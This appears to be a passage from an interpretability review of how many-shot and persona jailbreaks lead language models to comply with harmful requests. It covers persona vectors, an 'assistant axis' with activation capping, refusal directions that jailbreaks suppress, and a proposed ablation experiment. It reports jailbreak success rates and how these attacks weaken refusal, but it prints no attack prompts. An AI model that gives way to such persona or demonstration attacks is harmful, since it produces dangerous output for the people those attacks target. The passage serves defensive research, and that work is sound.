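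The high correlations came mainly from differences between types of prompt. If prompts that encourage malice have higher projections and get more malicious answers than prompts that discourage it, the overall correlation will be high, even if the projection can't predict which answers to the same type of prompt will be most malicious. When Chen and colleagues compared prompts within each type, the correlations were more modest, so the vector is better for detecting obvious shifts than for explaining subtle ones.

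The demonstrations also displayed the trait that the vector measured, so a model that had learned only the task "answer maliciously" might produce the same rise in the projection. Bigelow and colleagues' experiment with rotated sentiment labels showed that a direction found in this way can control behaviour that involves no character. A better test would measure the malice projection after demonstrations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests but shows no malice towards the user.

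### Moving away from the assistant

*The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona, without assuming what replaces it. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, oracle and ghost. They averaged each model's internal states for each role, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, closely matched the direction along which the roles differed most.

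The researchers then used persona jailbreaks, which told the models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when they received only the harmful questions. Steering the models towards the assistant persona reduced the rate, usually because they redirected their answers to something harmless instead of refusing outright.

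A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes the internal state only when it has moved too far from the assistant. If h is the state, v the assistant axis and τ the lowest position allowed along it, the new state is

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v. Above τ, the state is unchanged. Below it, the formula brings the projection back up to τ. In Qwen and Llama, capping removed nearly 60 per cent of the harmful answers to persona jailbreaks without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. This is good causal evidence that a change of character helps such prompts to work. About 40 per cent of the harmful answers remained, which could mean that the persona acts partly through other directions, or simply that a stronger cap would have been needed.

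In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant. States near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, so if a many-shot prompt produced compliance while the model stayed at that end, the result would be hard to reconcile with the persona explanation.

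In harmless conversations, a model's position on the axis depended mainly on the latest user message. Practical how-to questions and well-defined tasks kept it close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away. Many harmful demonstrations are phrased as how-to questions, and so is the request that follows them. If form matters most, two hundred such demonstrations might cause little movement. But the conversations contained no harmful demonstrations, and a long run of harmful answers could well affect the model differently from ordinary how-to questions.

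### A direction for harmful continuation

An appendix by Liu and colleagues comes closest to a causal test with harmful examples in the prompt. In their other experiments, harmful content combined with a request to continue it had produced misalignment, so they looked for a direction inside gpt-oss-20B associated with that combination. They took the difference the request made when the content was harmful and subtracted the difference it made when the content was safe. This removed from the direction, as far as possible, the effects of harmful content alone and of the request alone.

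The direction worked as a measurement. On new financial material, the projection onto it rose when harmful content and the request appeared together, and this effect was larger than for any of 100 random directions. A direction found with financial advice also worked for advice about extreme sports.

Steering, however, did not show that the direction drives the behaviour. Without steering, 20.3 per cent of answers to financial prompts with the continuation request were misaligned. Subtracting the direction at three increasing strengths gave 12.5, 12.5 and 18.8 per cent. If the direction had been driving the behaviour, stronger steering should have had a larger effect, at least until it made the answers incoherent. Some control directions reduced misalignment as much or more. Random directions gave rates between 6 and 22 per cent, one for content gave 6.2 per cent, and one for style gave 18.8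 per cent. Adding the direction lowered the rate to 9.4 per cent instead of raising it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the direction is only a correlate of the behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism.

This is weak evidence against a persona. The researchers built the direction from a continuation request rather than a character's traits, and they steered with it at one layer of one model. The samples also seem small. The rates would fit 64 answers per condition, which would make the fall from 20.3 to 12.5 per cent a difference of five answers. But the result shows that a direction can track harmful behaviour closely in new settings and still fail a causal test, which makes the correlations from persona vectors harder to rely on.

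### Refusal can weaken without a persona

Even a clear loss of refusal inside the model would not show what caused it. *HARC* (2026), a paper about defences, distinguishes a direction for whether a request is harmful from a direction for refusing it, and compares how three jailbreaks affect them as the model reads the prompt. A persona jailbreak suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction intact. An attack based on computer code suppressed both, so the rest of the network received much the same signals for harmful requests as for harmless ones. A third, automated attack pushed the harmfulness direction below its normal range while refusal remained active. With the persona jailbreak and the automated attack, both signals returned strongly after the model had started its answer, but too late to change the answer.

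Measuring the same two directions after harmful demonstrations would help narrow down the explanations. If the model still represented the request as harmful while refusal was weak, the pattern would match the persona jailbreak, though it would also fit a model following an implied instruction to imitate. If both directions were weak, a change in how the model represents the request would be enough to explain its compliance. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that such a change alone, without any added character, can make two small models answer most harmful requests.

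Refusal depends on more than one direction, so there is no single direction that a persona would have to switch off. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified several refusal directions in a model and found that prompt-based jailbreaks weakened them by 10 to 58 per cent. A persona could have this effect, but so could a learned rule, a long prompt or a request to continue a pattern.

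### The missing removal test

No published experiment appears to have removed a persona direction, or switched off function-vector heads, in a model that was complying because of harmful demonstrations in its prompt. Researchers have intervened on persona features and directions in models they had trained on bad data or steered directly. They have also applied activation capping to prompted models, but those prompts named the character for the model to play. Chen and colleagues only took measurements in their many-shot experiments, and Liu and colleagues steered with a direction for harmful continuation.

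The missing experiment would start with an open chat model that refuses a set of harmful requests without demonstrations but answers many of them after, say, 128 demonstrations. Researchers would remove a persona direction in one run and switch off the function-vector heads in another, with random directions and random heads as controls. In each run, they would also test whether the model could still learn a harmless task from the same number of demonstrations. If removing the persona direction restored refusal but left harmless learning intact, that would be the first direct evidence for the persona explanation. The run without function-vector heads would show whether compliance and harmless learning share a mechanism.

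A drop in compliance would not be enough to establish the persona explanation. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a behaviour whatever the demonstrations have contributed, so pushing a model towards its usual assistant character could restore refusal even if the demonstrations had taught only a rule. The researchers would therefore need to apply the same intervention to compliance produced in another way, for example by a jailbreak that does not activate persona features. If the persona explanation is right, removing the persona direction should reduce many-shot compliance by considerably more than it reduces that other compliance.
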